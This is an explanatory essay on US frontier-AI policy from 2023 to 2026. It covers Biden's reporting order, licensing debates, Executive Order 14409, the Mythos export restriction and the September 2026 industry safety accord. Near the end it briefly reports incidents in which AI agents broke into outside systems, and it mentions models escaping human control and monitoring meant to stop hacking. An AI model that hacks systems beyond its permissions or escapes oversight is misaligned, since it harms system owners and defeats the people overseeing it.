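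Mark and Scher observe that governments tend to regulate after a disaster, as when Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration following a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They fear that a reactive approach to AI may come too late, but they also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. If a licensing agency needed two years to revise its tests, those tests could miss the dangers of new models.

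### Whether licenses protect large companies

Altman's proposal made some people suspicious because OpenAI already had the leading model, and a license could keep competitors out. For example, if getting a license costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and delay, that adds 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million model but 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one.

A high threshold, like those in the order and in Altman's version, removes much of this problem. The problem could return if regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with better training methods. Large companies could also influence the standards, since they employ many of the experts regulators would consult. Developers who publish their models' weights would find it especially hard to meet any condition that applied after release.

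Section 5.3 of the order shows that Biden's staff shared the general concern about concentration, but neither the order nor Buchanan's 2024 interview gives it as a reason for avoiding licenses. In October 2023, the lack of a statute authorizing a general license was enough to rule one out. The other two objections are more relevant to how Congress should design such a license.

### Where the order left room for stronger rules

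The drafters left room for rules stricter than reporting. Section 4.4(a)(i)(B) required the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The recommendations had to include requirements for safety evaluations, and could also have included requiring a license before training or release.

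Section 4.6 also called for recommendations on how to regulate models with published weights, and section 4.3 started work on making infrastructure guidelines mandatory. These clauses gave agencies no new power over companies, but they let officials prepare a case for Congress. However, Homeland Security's published recommendations were nonbinding, and Congress had passed no law on the most capable models when Biden left office.

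### Too far, too weak or a sound first step?

Critics who thought the order went too far, including Republican lawmakers and free-market researchers, objected that Biden was using the Defense Production Act, a law about defense supplies, to supervise a new industry without a vote in Congress. They could also argue that reporting prepares for control, because it gives officials a list of the companies and the staff to watch them. The best reply is that the order gave those officials no power to stop anything. Reporting would also have cost the few companies concerned very little, which answers the complaint about the burden better than the objection to using the Act.

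The opposite complaint is that the order lacked force. It set no minimum safety standard for private models, and developers could go ahead despite alarming test results. Biden's defenders can reply that he could not give himself powers that Congress had withheld. Buchanan said the administration was using its executive authority "to the fullest", and a license requirement without a statute would probably have failed in court. This reply justifies the limited duties on AI developers, but not weak rules in areas that Biden controlled directly, such as federal agencies' purchases of personal data.

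Buchanan saw the order as groundwork. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office and that the next team would have to address. Klein found such conversations frustrating because they began with the idea that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away.

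Buchanan's is the fairest of the three judgments, though the strongest objection to it is that the next administration was free to revoke the order and did so on its first day. Reporting suited what the government knew and could lawfully demand in 2023, and it would have given a later regulator useful evidence. The weakness was that the next step depended on a successor or on a Congress that had not acted.

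### Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Trump then drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review such models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump withdrew this first draft over concerns about innovation, and that his former AI adviser David Sacks dropped his opposition after the review period was cut to 30 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, says the cut was probably good because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

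Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 of that order differs from Biden's reporting rule in almost every respect.

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a published number of training operations | Those that the director of the National Security Agency designates, using classified tests |
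| Danger assessed | Several, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying | Advanced cyber abilities |
| What developers provide | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access to the model |
| When | From the planning of a model onward | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| License | None | None; section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes one |

Testing what a model can do is a better way to judge its danger than counting the operations used to train it, and access to the model lets officials check a company's results. But developers cannot see all of a classified test, and section 3 does not cover biological weapons or models that escape human control. The 30-day period also ends with the release to trusted partners rather than the public release. Developers and the government choose those partners together so that hospitals or banks, for example,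 could repair their systems before everyone else gets the model.

Section 3 does not cover what happens if the testers need more time or disagree with the developer. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can apparently go ahead, but the Brennan Center noted that companies know they could face legal and financial consequences for doing so.

### How the framework has worked

Companies soon had an example of such consequences. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to require Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version. Another company had apparently warned that hostile states could get around the models' safeguards. The public lost access altogether, probably because an AI company cannot easily verify every user's nationality.

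Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute and contradict section 3(c).

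The contradiction is more practical than legal. Section 3(c) limits only what officials can read into section 3, while the department acted against Anthropic under export law. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it was in a poor position to do so after watching the government force a rival's product off the market.

This informal control also lacks the safeguards of a license, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. An administration could use it to favor one company or punish another. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, though the administration's allies denied that the dispute had influenced the export decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that companies could challenge in court. Stratfor's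 *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises the separate concern that limits on American releases could help Chinese competitors.

Both episodes happened before the voluntary framework was ready, so they are poor evidence of how it works now. CBS News reported that the administration completed the framework in August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

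### The accord of September 2026

A series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems increased pressure for rules. On September 29, Trump and the heads or representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls over what their models can do, monitoring to stop models from hacking other systems, checks by outside evaluators, and oversight by an independent board committee.

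Trump called the voluntary AI safety agreement "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings to themselves, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The agreement therefore provides for less disclosure than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports. Its outside checks on a company's own controls are a useful addition, because several recent failures involved agents that companies were running themselves.

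Londono (2026) considers the agreement in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded to the news by calling for legal liability and regulation instead. The signatories also disagreed with the administration about the agreement's importance. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

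In 2023, about three months after the voluntary commitments, Biden imposed a legal duty to report. The 2026 agreement mentions future "laws or regulations", but Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive".

Duball reported that Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most capable models, also said that AI has "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them "are still under discussion". Members of Congress have introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. In 2026, as in 2023, a general license would need a law, because an executive order cannot create one.
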